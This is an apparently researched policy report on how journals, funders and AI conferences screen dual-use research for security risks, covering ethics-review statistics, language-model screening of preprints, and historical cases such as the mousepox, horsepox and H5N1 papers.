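ASM's committee of current and former NSABB members probably comes closest to having all three kinds of expertise. But there are few such people, and even ASM has wanted outside help. In 2014 the chair of its journals board and two former NSABB members called for a national board to advise editors and institutions. They thought editors and institutions might not know enough to decide alone. Journal editors at an NSABB meeting in 2008 had already agreed that an international board would be useful. According to Harris, those at the meeting also saw a need for shared lists of experts and a database of how past cases turned out. The database might have been the most useful of these, since it would have let reviewers learn from one another's decisions.

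Some countries set up national bodies. *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research* describes a joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy that has advised universities on security-relevant research since 2014. In Denmark, a government centre licenses projects that could produce technology with direct weapons potential. The centre told Rappert in January 2014 that it had not identified any DURC publications. An advisory body can advise only on cases brought to it, so someone has to be suspicious enough to contact it.

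Checklists are meant to prompt that suspicion. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes a free web tool from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. A team of specialists rewrote questions from existing guidance for yes-or-no answers, and a committee of researchers and safety experts reviewed the draft. Researchers answer the tool's 15 questions with "yes", "no" or "unknown". More "yes" answers mean dual-use potential is more likely, and a single "yes" or "unknown" should lead to a talk with the institution's biorisk adviser. If every answer is "no", a problem is unlikely but still possible.

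Eleven of the Quickscan's 15 questions are about the organism or toxin, such as whether the work might make it spread more easily. Three are about the consequences of misuse. Only one is about whether others could use the new knowledge or technology maliciously, and the researcher answering it probably has no way of knowing. None is about what is already public. The Quickscan is therefore a good reminder of things a biologist can recognise, but the adviser has to supply the rest.

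Nobody can easily check how well the tool works, because for security reasons it doesn't send or store the answers. An older exercise at NIH gives some idea of what happens after a first screen. Reviewers looked at 734 research registration documents and marked 1.6%, about a dozen projects, as possible DURC. After a closer look, they decided that none could readily be used to cause public harm, as Holtcamp reports. The first screen picked out projects to discuss, but the conclusion still rested on the reviewers' own judgment of the threat.

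### What judging an AI paper would take

A paper on a flaw in widely used software is in some ways easier to judge than the mousepox paper. The reviewer can ask the software's maker whether a fix exists and estimate how many machines still lack it. The reviewer still needs to know how criminals attack such systems, because a clever new attack adds little if they can get in with stolen passwords. A dangerous paper may also become fairly safe within days, once most users have installed the fix, although the fix itself can show attackers where to look.

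Papers on biological design tools (AI models trained on biological data) need a reviewer who understands both machine learning and the biology, or two reviewers who talk to each other. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that designs antibodies against influenza. Someone could misuse the same model to help a virus attach to its host's cells. The manuscript might describe only the antibodies, so a reviewer would have to work out what else the model can do, probably by testing it. The risk would also depend on whether the authors planned to release the model, which a reviewer might not know. Such models can increasingly predict results that once took animal experiments, so a reviewer can't assume that an attacker without a laboratory is harmless.

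Research on training AI models may be several steps removed from any harm. A method that halves the cost of training helps nearly everyone who trains models, including a few people with bad intentions, and any damage would come from models that don't exist yet. The word "directly" in the DURC definition would exclude most such work. A cheap way to strip the safeguards from a model is a more direct danger. A reviewer judging it would need to know which capable models anyone can download and whether simpler methods already work on them.

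### Who reviews for ethics at AI conferences

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers can put an ethics flag on a paper, which sends it to a separate group of ethics reviewers. For 2022 the organisers invited 328 people with varied backgrounds in AI ethics, and 128 accepted, as Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. The organisers sorted their expertise into seven areas:

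- discrimination, bias and fairness
- evaluation of data and algorithms
- inappropriate applications and impact
- privacy and security
- legal compliance
- research integrity
- responsible research practice

An algorithm then assigned reviewers to papers. Some participants complained that the categories made it hard to match a paper with someone who understood its problem.

Ethics reviewers often didn't know why a paper had been flagged. Technical reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track, and more than 112 of the flags came without any explanation. The form had no space for one. In 115 cases the technical reviewers had not even ticked an area, so someone had to check those papers by hand, and 103 had no apparent ethical issue. Many of these flags may have been careless, but if a technical reviewer had noticed something subtle, an ethics reviewer from another field would have had little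 chance of finding it.

NeurIPS (2023) reported that 396 ethics reviewers signed up in 2023, three times as many as in 2022, which reduced each reviewer's workload. Technical reviewers in the main track now also had to name at least one area of concern for each paper they flagged. NeurIPS counted 362 flagged papers in 2022, 80 of them with no area named. Both figures are lower than those of Luccioni and colleagues, and NeurIPS did not explain the difference. It also did not say how many of the 396 ethics reviewers knew anything about pathogens or malicious software.

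The categories have changed little since. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reproduces a NeurIPS form with eight areas, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) shows the 2026 form from ICML, another leading AI conference, with six. Both list "privacy and security", but their examples are things like consent and personal data. A reviewer worried about a biological design tool would probably tick "inappropriate potential applications", for which both forms give human rights as the example, and might get an ethics reviewer who specialises in human rights. The ICML form has an optional box for explaining the flag. The organisers could easily add a category for weapons or hacking, but they would then have to find people to review the papers in it.

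### Whether language models can judge instead

Language models could fill part of the gap, since they were trained on much of the published science and can review papers continuously. Some evaluators already use them in place of specialists. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried automated grading of AI-written answers and laboratory protocols because human experts are expensive.

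It is less clear how well the automated judges agree with specialists. *SciHazard* (2026), which tests how AI models respond to hazardous scientific requests, criticises common automated judges for lacking expertise and relying on superficial cues. It introduces a scorer that looks up relevant information before deciding, and this scorer matched expert ratings more closely than the alternatives did. That is encouraging, but an answer to an openly harmful question is easier to recognise as dangerous than a legitimate paper with a worrying result.

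Sharma, Singh and colleagues (*The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, 2026) came closer to real screening. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, score the titles and abstracts of 1,000 biology preprints selected by a keyword filter. The model flagged 232. There was no large-scale human check, so nobody knows how many of the 232 a virologist or a security analyst would have flagged.

None of these projects compared the verdicts of language models and specialists on the same full papers. In such a test, the models would probably do best on the public record, most of which is text, and worst on threat knowledge, much of which is secret or was never written down. The test would need several specialists for each paper, because experts disagree so widely that one expert's verdict is a poor standard.

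## How many dangerous papers screening misses

Nobody knows how many dangerous papers life-science journals have let through. The best measurement of missed papers comes from an AI conference, where two committees read the same submissions and each seems to have found only about one in eight of the papers that deserved an ethics flag. The estimate depends on three papers that both committees flagged, and it covers every kind of ethical concern, so it is only a rough guide to how often reviewers overlook a paper that could help an attacker.

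### Why misses are hard to count

Missed papers are harder to count than mistaken flags because nobody looks again at a paper the editor didn't flag. A flagged paper gets a closer review, which usually shows whether the flag was a mistake. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) could estimate how many of that year's flags were unnecessary, but they found missed papers difficult to quantify "since we don't know what we missed".

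Someone also has to decide which papers were dangerous, and the answer can change. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that information can become more hazardous over time, for instance when a technique it depends on gets much cheaper. A reviewer might rightly clear a paper in 2005 that would worry any specialist in 2025. Calling that a mistake would be unfair, but leaving the paper out of the count would understate the danger now in print. The sensible standard for judging a screen is what a well-informed panel would have said about the paper at the time.

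Institutions seldom recheck old studies to see whether screening missed a dangerous one. Rappert mentions a reported remark by the director of the NIH institute that distributed much of America's biodefence research money. The director indicated that in recent decades NIH had never concluded in retrospect that it should not have funded or published a study. This is reassuring only if someone rechecked those studies.

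### Four ways to miss a dangerous paper

A paper's hazard may lie outside the categories that reviewers check. The US rules of 2021 used a fixed list of agents, and Musunuri and colleagues noted that institutions did not have to assess work on the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers could volunteer concerns about work outside the list. Canada required institutions to assess all work with pathogens and toxins. A second reviewer using the same list will usually miss the same papers, so counting these misses requires rechecking cleared papers against broader criteria.

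Some results become hazardous only in combination with other work. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle, in which one piece is less hazardous while many others are still unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover matters most. That piece may be a general-purpose technique or a practical skill rather than an experimental result. Suppose a harmful project needs four pieces, and four journals each publish one. At least the first three editors could be right that their paper is harmless without the others. It is then unclear whether to count one miss or four, and rechecking each paper separately might find none.

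Reviewers may also see a hazard and judge it acceptable. These cases are the easiest to find, because the journal will probably have a record of the discussion, but also the hardest to classify, because the paper is a false negative only if the judgment was wrong. Musunuri and colleagues list four famous controversies, over the 1918 influenza virus, two kinds of bird flu and horsepox, in which the editors, committees and advisers who considered the papers ultimately favoured publication.

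Finally, researchers may never submit a dangerous paper for screening. Preprints reach readers before any journal reviews them, and data can circulate even sooner. In *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, Bezuidenhout and Morrison (2016) observe that people discussing dual use concentrate on peer-reviewed articles and give little attention to raw data, databases and informal sharing. Meanwhile, many funders want data released before publication. Laboratories on the publicly funded Human Genome Project, for example, agreed to post all but the shortest stretches of sequence within 24 hours of producing them. A journal's sensitivity covers only the material it receives, so its screen could be excellent while most of the dangerous material in its field bypassed it.

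### What people noticed about the mousepox paper

The mousepox paper was published in 2001, two years before journals adopted security screening, so it doesn't count as a screening miss. But several groups looked at the work before publication, and their experience shows the difficulties a screen would have faced.

A biosafety committee at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and a government committee on genetic manipulation reviewed the proposal before the experiment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had pointed out that the altered virus might kill the mice, though they thought it unlikely. Ron Jackson, one of the two lead scientists, recalled that neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. The CSIRO committee's job was to consider risks to people and the environment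 from the experiment itself, not what a reader might learn from the results.

Once they had the result, Jackson and his colleague Ian Ramshaw considered the risk of misuse. They consulted other Australian scientists and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The head of CSIRO also asked the Australian government, which had no objection because it found no violation of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Compliance with the convention was a poor test for an information hazard, because the convention bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, and a paper from peaceful research can easily comply while still being useful to someone who wants to break the treaty.

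We know less about what the referees and editors at the *Journal of Virology* noticed. The Federation of American Scientists says only that nobody expected problems, since the journal had published similar papers in 1996 and 1998. The public alarm began with an article in *New Scientist*. Shortly before publication, Ramshaw gave the magazine an interview on another subject and mentioned the forthcoming paper and its obvious implications for the smallpox vaccine. According to the federation, the magazine timed its article to coincide with the paper, and Jackson thought the article sensationalised the work.

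The researchers and their advisers saw the hazard and accepted it, while the biosafety committees were looking for a different kind of problem. A referee using the Fink list of 2003 would have had good reason to flag the paper, because the list includes research that makes a vaccine ineffective. But a flag probably would not have changed anything, because an editor looking for a second opinion could hardly have found a better-qualified adviser than Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

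Specialists still disagree about whether publication was a mistake. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government thought it safer to publish, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar virus without realising the danger. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it prompted work on smallpox drugs. Others thought it could only endanger the public. A second team at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Lewis and colleagues don't give a verdict, but they think disclosure needs a stronger justification when the worst case is a catastrophe for civilisation.

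If the result was predictable, it is hard to say which paper screening missed. Jackson counted four earlier papers with comparable findings, and those could be the misses instead of the 2001 paper. Someone who agrees with Henderson would count no misses.

### The horsepox paper, which a committee approved

In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper in which scientists at the University of Alberta and a colleague described making horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to the virus that causes smallpox. The journal's publisher, PLOS, screened the manuscript by referring it to a dual-use committee of editors and outside experts.

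The committee considered whether the study might provide new information that someone could misuse to make smallpox. It found that the work relied on known methods and unanimously supported publication, according to a statement in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018). Contagion Live's *Orthopoxvirus Synthesis* reported that PLOS said the benefits outweighed the risk. The committee gave particular weight to the prospect of better vaccines.

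Nobody overlooked the hazard of the horsepox paper. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018), two of the scientists responsible, accept that their work is dual use research of concern (DURC). They say that four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. According to Coyne, in *Horsepox*, the virologist Volker Thiel handled the paper as academic editor. Thiel later called the worry about smallpox valid, but in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) he saw no major change in the likelihood that someone would recreate the disease. He was defending a paper he had helped to publish, so his opinion is not independent evidence that the committee was right.

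*Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) argues against publishing the horsepox paper. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, reports that several people in science and public health wrote to the publisher, PLOS, to advise against publication. PLOS replied that its committee had reviewed the paper, but it did not publish the committee's deliberations. A synthetic biologist who advised the World Health Organization (WHO) on smallpox research said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do, while some virologists saw no major technical advance. Inglesby thought it unwise to put the full details in one manuscript even if those virologists were right. PLOS's committee had compared the paper with what was already known, and such a comparison can easily overlook how much it helps a reader to have everything in one place.

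The promised benefits look weaker than the committee seems to have assumed. According to Inglesby, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared its own strain of horsepox, which would have made the synthesis unnecessary for vaccine research. He also saw no sign that anyone would pay for the years of work a new vaccine would need. In CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz called the benefits "illusory, unneeded, and unlikely even". Noyce and Evans answer that there is no consensus on whether the world needs another smallpox vaccine, and that the same methods could help to develop cancer treatments. Even if both benefits are real, Inglesby seems right that researchers could have studied the vaccine without publishing the whole process.

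The two sides' views of the risk are closer than they first appear. Noyce and Evans say the work requires advanced training and facilities that few people have. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* concludes that the information would help only highly experienced people, who would still need extra time and money. Inglesby worries about a capable scientific group that has decided to make smallpox at a time when almost nobody is immune, and doesn't claim that amateurs could use the information. The two sides still disagree about how much a little help to such a group matters when the possible harm is so large. Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty should usually make reviewers more cautious, because underestimating a hazard is worse than overestimating it.

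The critics are more convincing about the benefits, and the size of the risk remains uncertain, so publishing the full details was probably a mistake. But a more alert referee or a better keyword search would not have prevented it, because screening had already flagged the paper.

The work had also received little outside scrutiny earlier. David Evans sat on WHO's smallpox research committee, but Inglesby says the committee learned of the work only after it was complete. Noyce and Evans say they had informed WHO of their research interests, but the committee could still have been unaware of this project. Evans thought the authorities might not have fully appreciated the project's significance.

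### Two committees and the same 882 papers

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS ran an experiment that gives a rare estimate of how much reviewers miss. They picked 10% of submissions at random, copied them and gave the two copies to separate committees of reviewers and chairs. Neither committee knew that there was a second copy. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews went out. One committee flagged 23 of these for ethics review and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists. (There were really many pairs of committees, but it is simpler to treat them as two.)

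Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a pond. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If an eighth of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably took about an eighth of the fish.

Here the first committee had "marked" 3 of the second committee's 22 papers, or 13.6%. If it found the same share of all the papers that deserved a flag, then its own 23 flags were 13.6% of the total:

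total = 23 ÷ (3/22) = 23 × 22 ÷ 3 ≈ 169

The second committee flagged 22 of the about 169 flag-worthy papers (13.0%), so each committee found about 13% of them. Together the committees flagged 42 different papers and missed about 127.

The flags were not simply random. If both committees had picked papers at random, they would have agreed on 0.6 papers on average, with about a 2% chance of agreeing on three or more.

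Bengio and colleagues report that reviewers at the same conference flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, but only eight of these received flags from more than one reviewer. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers. If exactly three read each paper and worked independently, these counts imply that one reviewer notices about 3% of flag-worthy papers and a group of three about 9%. The true figures may be higher, because a reviewer who saw a colleague's flag had little reason to add another.

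### What weakens the estimate

With only 3 shared papers out of 22, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 3% to 35%.

The flags also covered every sort of ethical concern, from plagiarism to underpaid data workers. Misuse would fit best under "inappropriate potential applications" or "privacy and security", which accounted for 52 and 51 of the 265 flagged papers. Even if all of those were about misuse, they would make up less than two fifths of the total. Some flagged papers did involve security, such as attacks on publicly deployed systems without adequate warning to the people responsible for them. We cannot tell from the experiment whether reviewers are better or worse at noticing an attack on a real product than a missing consent form.

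Unnecessary flags inflate the estimated total. Some reviewers flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Among flagged papers with two ethics reviews, at least one ethics reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61%. In 58% of those, or about 35% of all flagged papers with two ethics reviews, neither reviewer saw an issue. If the same share of flags on the duplicated papers was unjustified, and all three shared flags were justified, the committees made about 15 and 14 justified flags. The estimated total then falls from 169 to about 70, and sensitivity rises to about 20%.

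Shared blind spots have the opposite effect, making sensitivity look better than it is, because papers with a kind of problem that neither committee can recognise never enter the calculation. NeurIPS received at least some papers like this. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, as well as unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices.

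| Assumption | Flag-worthy papers among 882 | Share each committee found |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag was justified | 169 | 13% |
| 35% of flags were unjustified, but none of the shared ones | about 70 | about 20% |
| The same, plus 70 papers that no reviewer would recognise | about 140 | about 10% |

The 70 unrecognised papers in the last row are invented to show the size of the effect.

More fundamentally, the fish formula assumes a fixed number of fish, but whether a paper deserves an ethics flag is partly a matter of opinion. In about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews, one expert saw an ethical issue and the other did not. The two committees in the same experiment also chose papers to highlight with special presentations. One chose 29, the other chose 25, and they agreed on three. The formula would give a misleading estimate of about 242 papers that deserved highlighting.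 It makes more sense to say that the committees had different tastes. Differences in judgment probably explain some of the disagreement over ethics flags too.

Even with these weaknesses, the experiment is strong evidence that a single group of reviewers is unreliable at picking out the rare papers that raise a special concern. Most of the flags depended on who read the paper. NeurIPS reported later flag rates of around 4% for 2022 and 2023, but these don't show whether agreement improved, since reviewers can flag more papers without agreeing any better on which ones.

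### Machine screening of bioRxiv

Software at least applies the same search to every paper. In May 2026 Sharma and colleagues reported on 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They first searched titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents and for technical and policy terms, which left 2,361 preprints (4.5%). GPT-4.1 then scored each of the 1,000 most recent of these three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. A preprint was flagged if its average score on any criterion was 3 or more.

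The machine flagged 232 preprints. If the other 1,361 were similar, it would have flagged about 548 in the full set, or roughly 1% of everything posted. That is more than 25 times the rate at Nature, where editors flagged about 4 papers in 10,000. Only 114 of the 232 met one of the DURC criteria. The rest met only criteria for potential pandemic pathogens or for risky technical detail. If only the DURC flags are counted, the machine's rate is still about 13 times Nature's.

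The machine flags are very unlikely to all be correct. The model's instructions allowed a score of 3 when an abstract gave clear contextual evidence of a concern, such as the choice of a particular animal model, and plenty of ordinary public-health research would meet that standard. Sharma and colleagues say that a flag does not mean a preprint is dangerous. If every flag were correct, and Nature received a similar mix of papers, its editors would have missed at least 96% of the papers that deserved a closer look. If only one flag in 27 deserved an editor's attention, the two rates would be about equal.

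Without a human check, the true share could be nearer one in 27 or one in two. The scores also varied between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between runs on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. GPT-4.1's agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the criterion, and on 9 of the 17 criteria it fell below 0.67, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. The model was least consistent on routes to making or obtaining an agent and on details relevant to weapons, the criteria closest to actual misuse. Abstracts rarely include such details, so the model had little information for scoring them. The scores also depended on the model used, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b giving the preprints an average score about a sixth of GPT-4.1's.

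The screen covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a hazard in the methods section, the supplementary files or the code. The keywords came from official lists, so the search could discard a preprint about an unlisted agent before the model scored it. As a control, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 of the more than 50,000 preprints that the keyword search had discarded, and their average score was close to zero. Even if none of the 500 deserved a flag, as many as 300 of the others still might.

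### Testing a screen with planted papers

Testing reviewers on papers with known problems would measure sensitivity directly, but neither the NeurIPS experiment nor the bioRxiv study did this. The NeurIPS organisers copied real submissions without knowing which had problems, and Sharma and colleagues used controls they expected to be harmless. The University of Washington's *Ethics Review Assignment*, a teaching exercise, comes a little closer. Students act as ethics reviewers for published machine-learning papers, partly to learn what they and others might miss.

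A trial at a real venue could use mock papers, written by specialists, that claim a worrying result but leave out or falsify whatever would make it work. A mock paper on hacking, for example, could describe an attack on a program that doesn't exist. Real hazardous papers would be a bad choice because the trial would expose them to more readers and experienced referees might recognise them. The mock papers should stick to dangers that are already widely discussed, so that they don't give anyone a new idea, and a separate security panel should check each one before use.

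Much of the rest of a planted-paper trial could follow the NeurIPS experiment. An ethics board approved that experiment in advance, and the call for papers warned that the organisers would run experiments on the review process. The organisers disguised the duplicate submissions by giving them the identification numbers of withdrawn ones, and only a few people had access to the data. Organisers of a planted-paper trial would also have to withdraw every mock paper before publication and tell the reviewers afterwards.

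Each mock paper should have a harmless twin on the same topic, since a reviewer who flags everything about viruses would otherwise appear to have perfect sensitivity. With 30 dangerous mock papers, the margin of error would be up to 18 percentage points, and with 100 it would be about 10. For a conference the size of NeurIPS in 2021, 100 mock papers and their twins would increase submissions by about 2%. A small journal would have to spread them over several years or share the trial with other journals. The organisers could publish the overall result but should probably tell only the venue which topics the reviewers missed, because authors could use that list to get dangerous work past them.

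Such a trial would measure how well reviewers recognise the dangers its designers thought of. If editors didn't know which papers were fake, it could also test whether they act on those dangers. It would provide no evidence about work that never reaches the venue and little about hazards that build up over many papers. Reviewers who knew about the trial might read more carefully than usual, which would make screening look more effective than it is. A venue could use this effect to keep its reviewers alert by planting a few fake papers every year.

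## What happened when life-science papers were redacted, delayed or rejected

Attempts to keep dangerous details out of the life-science literature have seldom worked for long. There are seven well-documented cases of an editor, official or author trying to withhold all or part of a paper for security reasons. Five of the papers later became public in full, another journal published the sixth, and nobody has reported what happened to the seventh. Editors have also quietly persuaded a few other authors to cut details. Some of those cuts may have lasted, but no one has published a list of them.

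### Papers that the NSABB cleared

The NSABB never came close to restricting four of the six manuscripts it reviewed. Two of the four, which reached the board in September 2005, were about the 1918 influenza virus. One described the reconstructed virus and the other described some of its genes. The concern was that a reader might use the data to recreate a pandemic strain. According to the NIH table that Harris supplied, the board recommended publication. It asked the authors to say more about the benefits to public health and wanted an editorial to accompany the papers. *Science* and *Nature* published them before the end of the year. The review imposed little burden, but it didn't end the debate over publication. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still treats publication of the full 1918 genome as a landmark example of open data creating dual-use concerns.

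The board reviewed a paper on the genetic diversity of smallpox virus in November 2005 and again recommended publication with added context. It had more difficulty with an anthrax vaccine paper in November 2011. Board members thought the manuscript might meet the DURC definition as written, but they also found significant flaws in its methods and interpretation of the results. They expected that correcting these flaws would remove most of the security concern, and the journal *Vaccine* later published the paper. In a case like this, ordinary peer review may do more good than redaction.

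### The milk-supply paper

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled what would happen if a terrorist put botulinum toxin in the US milk supply. Their paper included sensitive details about weak points in the dairy industry and how much toxin an attack would need. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish it on 25 May 2005, but the US Department of Health and Human Services asked for a delay because it thought the information would be useful to terrorists (McCook, *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*). The journal published the paper on 28 June, about a month late and without substantive changes (Check, 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*).

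HHS still objected, but it had no authority to overrule Bruce Alberts, then president of the National Academy of Sciences. In an editorial quoted in CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Alberts argued that a terrorist would learn nothing useful about quantities from the article.

The delay could not have kept the idea secret, because Wein had already described the scenario in a *New York Times* opinion piece that May. According to the National Academies' *Addressing Foodborne Threats to Health* (2006), this article started an intense debate, which the delay to the paper then fuelled. The request for secrecy therefore probably brought the paper more readers, an example of the attention hazard. The delay did give the Academy a few weeks to consider the department's objections.

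### The H5N1 papers

The NSABB has advised redaction only for two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each produced a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The sensitive details were the genetic changes and the methods used to find them. NIH, which had funded both teams, learned that the results were dual-use only when the teams submitted their manuscripts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013).

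The main result was public before the board gave its advice. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier had told an influenza conference that a "stupid" experiment had succeeded, and called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Newspapers covered the story eagerly. Redaction could still protect the details, but anyone who might want to misuse them knew that the experiment had worked.

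The board concluded that full publication would do more harm than good. It recommended that the journals print the general findings without the data and methods that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also urged the government to find a way to share the omitted details with researchers and health officials who needed them. HHS endorsed this advice in December 2011 and passed it to the authors and editors. Neither journal had to comply, but both delayed publication during the discussion.

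In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a small group of influenza and public health experts, who favoured publication without redaction. HHS stood by its advice to redact but promised to consider what it had heard. Meanwhile, Harris notes, the Dutch government stopped Fouchier from sending his paper to the American journal until he had received an export licence.

At the end of March the NSABB reviewed revised versions of both papers and dropped its advice to redact them. Its members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, but wanted further changes to his text. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about four and a half months after HHS announced the redaction advice, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after the announcement.

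The board attributed the reversal to new information in the manuscripts, unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, and a classified briefing. The results also sounded less alarming than the early headlines. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines worked against it. Fouchier's team found that its virus spread less easily than seasonal flu and caused milder disease.

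But the board also considered how withholding the details would affect pandemic preparation and international relations, and it didn't say how much weight it gave each factor. By March it was also clear how hard it would be to share the withheld details with selected scientists. Members who still thought redaction was best in principle might have voted for publication because redaction had become impractical. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that a flawed process had produced flawed decisions. The reversal is therefore only modest evidence that the papers were safe to publish.

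Because of the dispute, many leading influenza researchers agreed to pause related experiments in January 2012 and resumed them a year later. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors then decided not to redact key findings in future or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, the journal's editor, told the National Academies in 2016 that *Nature* had sought technical assessments of six worrying papers from 2015 and 2016 and had rejected none because of the risk.

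### Why redaction is legally awkward in the United States

Imperiale and Casadevall write in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that redacting the H5N1 papers was not feasible under US law. Classifying them was also impractical, because both teams had worked openly and one was in another country.

Export control causes much of the difficulty. US regulations restrict the export of technical information about many pathogens and toxins, including all those on the old DURC list. They exempt fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. If a researcher decides to withhold part of the results, that part can lose the exemption under a rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental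 research*.

Redacting a paper can be legally riskier for researchers than publishing it in full, because export controls don't cover published information but may cover what is withheld. Suppose a laboratory in Wisconsin publishes a flu paper without one sensitive table. The researchers might then need a licence to send the table to a laboratory in Thailand, or even to show it to a foreign colleague in their own building, because the regulations treat that as an export too. Mistakes can lead to fines or prison. If the researchers instead posted the table online, they would need no licence, however dangerous the table was, as long as no other restriction applied.

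Asking officials for advice does not cause the same problem, because under the current rule researchers who voluntarily submit a paper for government review can keep the exemption if they follow the review's outcome when they publish. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service warned that a grant requiring security review before publication would forfeit the exemption, but under the present text, results can regain it once the researchers have met the government's conditions and are free to publish without restriction. That helps when publication is temporarily delayed, but not when part of the results is permanently redacted, since that part never becomes free to publish.

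Export control is also poorly suited to the danger. The National Academies point out that it doesn't apply when one American gives information to another inside the United States. Yet investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an insider at a US government laboratory. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers who advised the Academies, warned that stricter rules could encourage researchers to publish quickly and skip security review.

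Harris is less troubled by the licensing requirement. She argues that requiring a licence is not the same as refusing access, and that the application process is an orderly, lawful way to decide who should see a redacted detail. This seems reasonable when only a few known laboratories need the detail. It would work less well in an influenza emergency, when laboratories in many countries might need the same data within days.

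### Why no managed-access system followed

The NSABB asked for managed access both when it recommended redaction and when it withdrew that recommendation. In March 2012 it said it expected findings that only some people should see to emerge "in the very near future." HHS explored managed access but gave it up as infeasible for the two H5N1 papers.

Withholding details would have required an institution to store them, decide who could read them and punish anyone who passed them on. No institution had the authority to do all this across borders. In *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, Kenneth Berns writes that there was no authority "able and willing to decide on distribution", given that one laboratory was Dutch and one journal was international. Campbell doubted that a university could keep such information secret. He also objected that scientists can't check or build on results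 they can't see, and that uncertainty about getting published might put young researchers off the field.

Restricting the two influenza papers could also have made a natural pandemic harder to detect. Health officials rely on samples of flu viruses shared between countries to spot new strains. In 2011, after years of negotiation, countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential in return for a share of the benefits from research on them. Some countries might have stopped sending samples if an American committee controlled who could read the results.

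The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal investment might overcome these problems, and pointed out that the government already vetted people who wanted to handle dangerous pathogens. The editors of *Science*, unlike those of *Nature*, supported an international system for readers with a "need to know". But once both papers were in print, the system had nothing to protect, and the pressure to build it probably faded. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommended secure platforms with different levels of access for high-risk data.

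### The "type H" botulinum toxin

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what appeared to be a new kind of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had found it in a sample from a baby with botulism. Scientists had antitoxins for all seven known types, A to G, but none seemed to work against the new toxin, which the team called type H.

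Arnon's team proposed leaving out the toxin's genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin before a treatment existed. The editors agreed and, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, planned to publish the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin. David Relman, a member of the NSABB, supported the approach in an accompanying editorial but warned that it could only work for a while, because the data would get out eventually.

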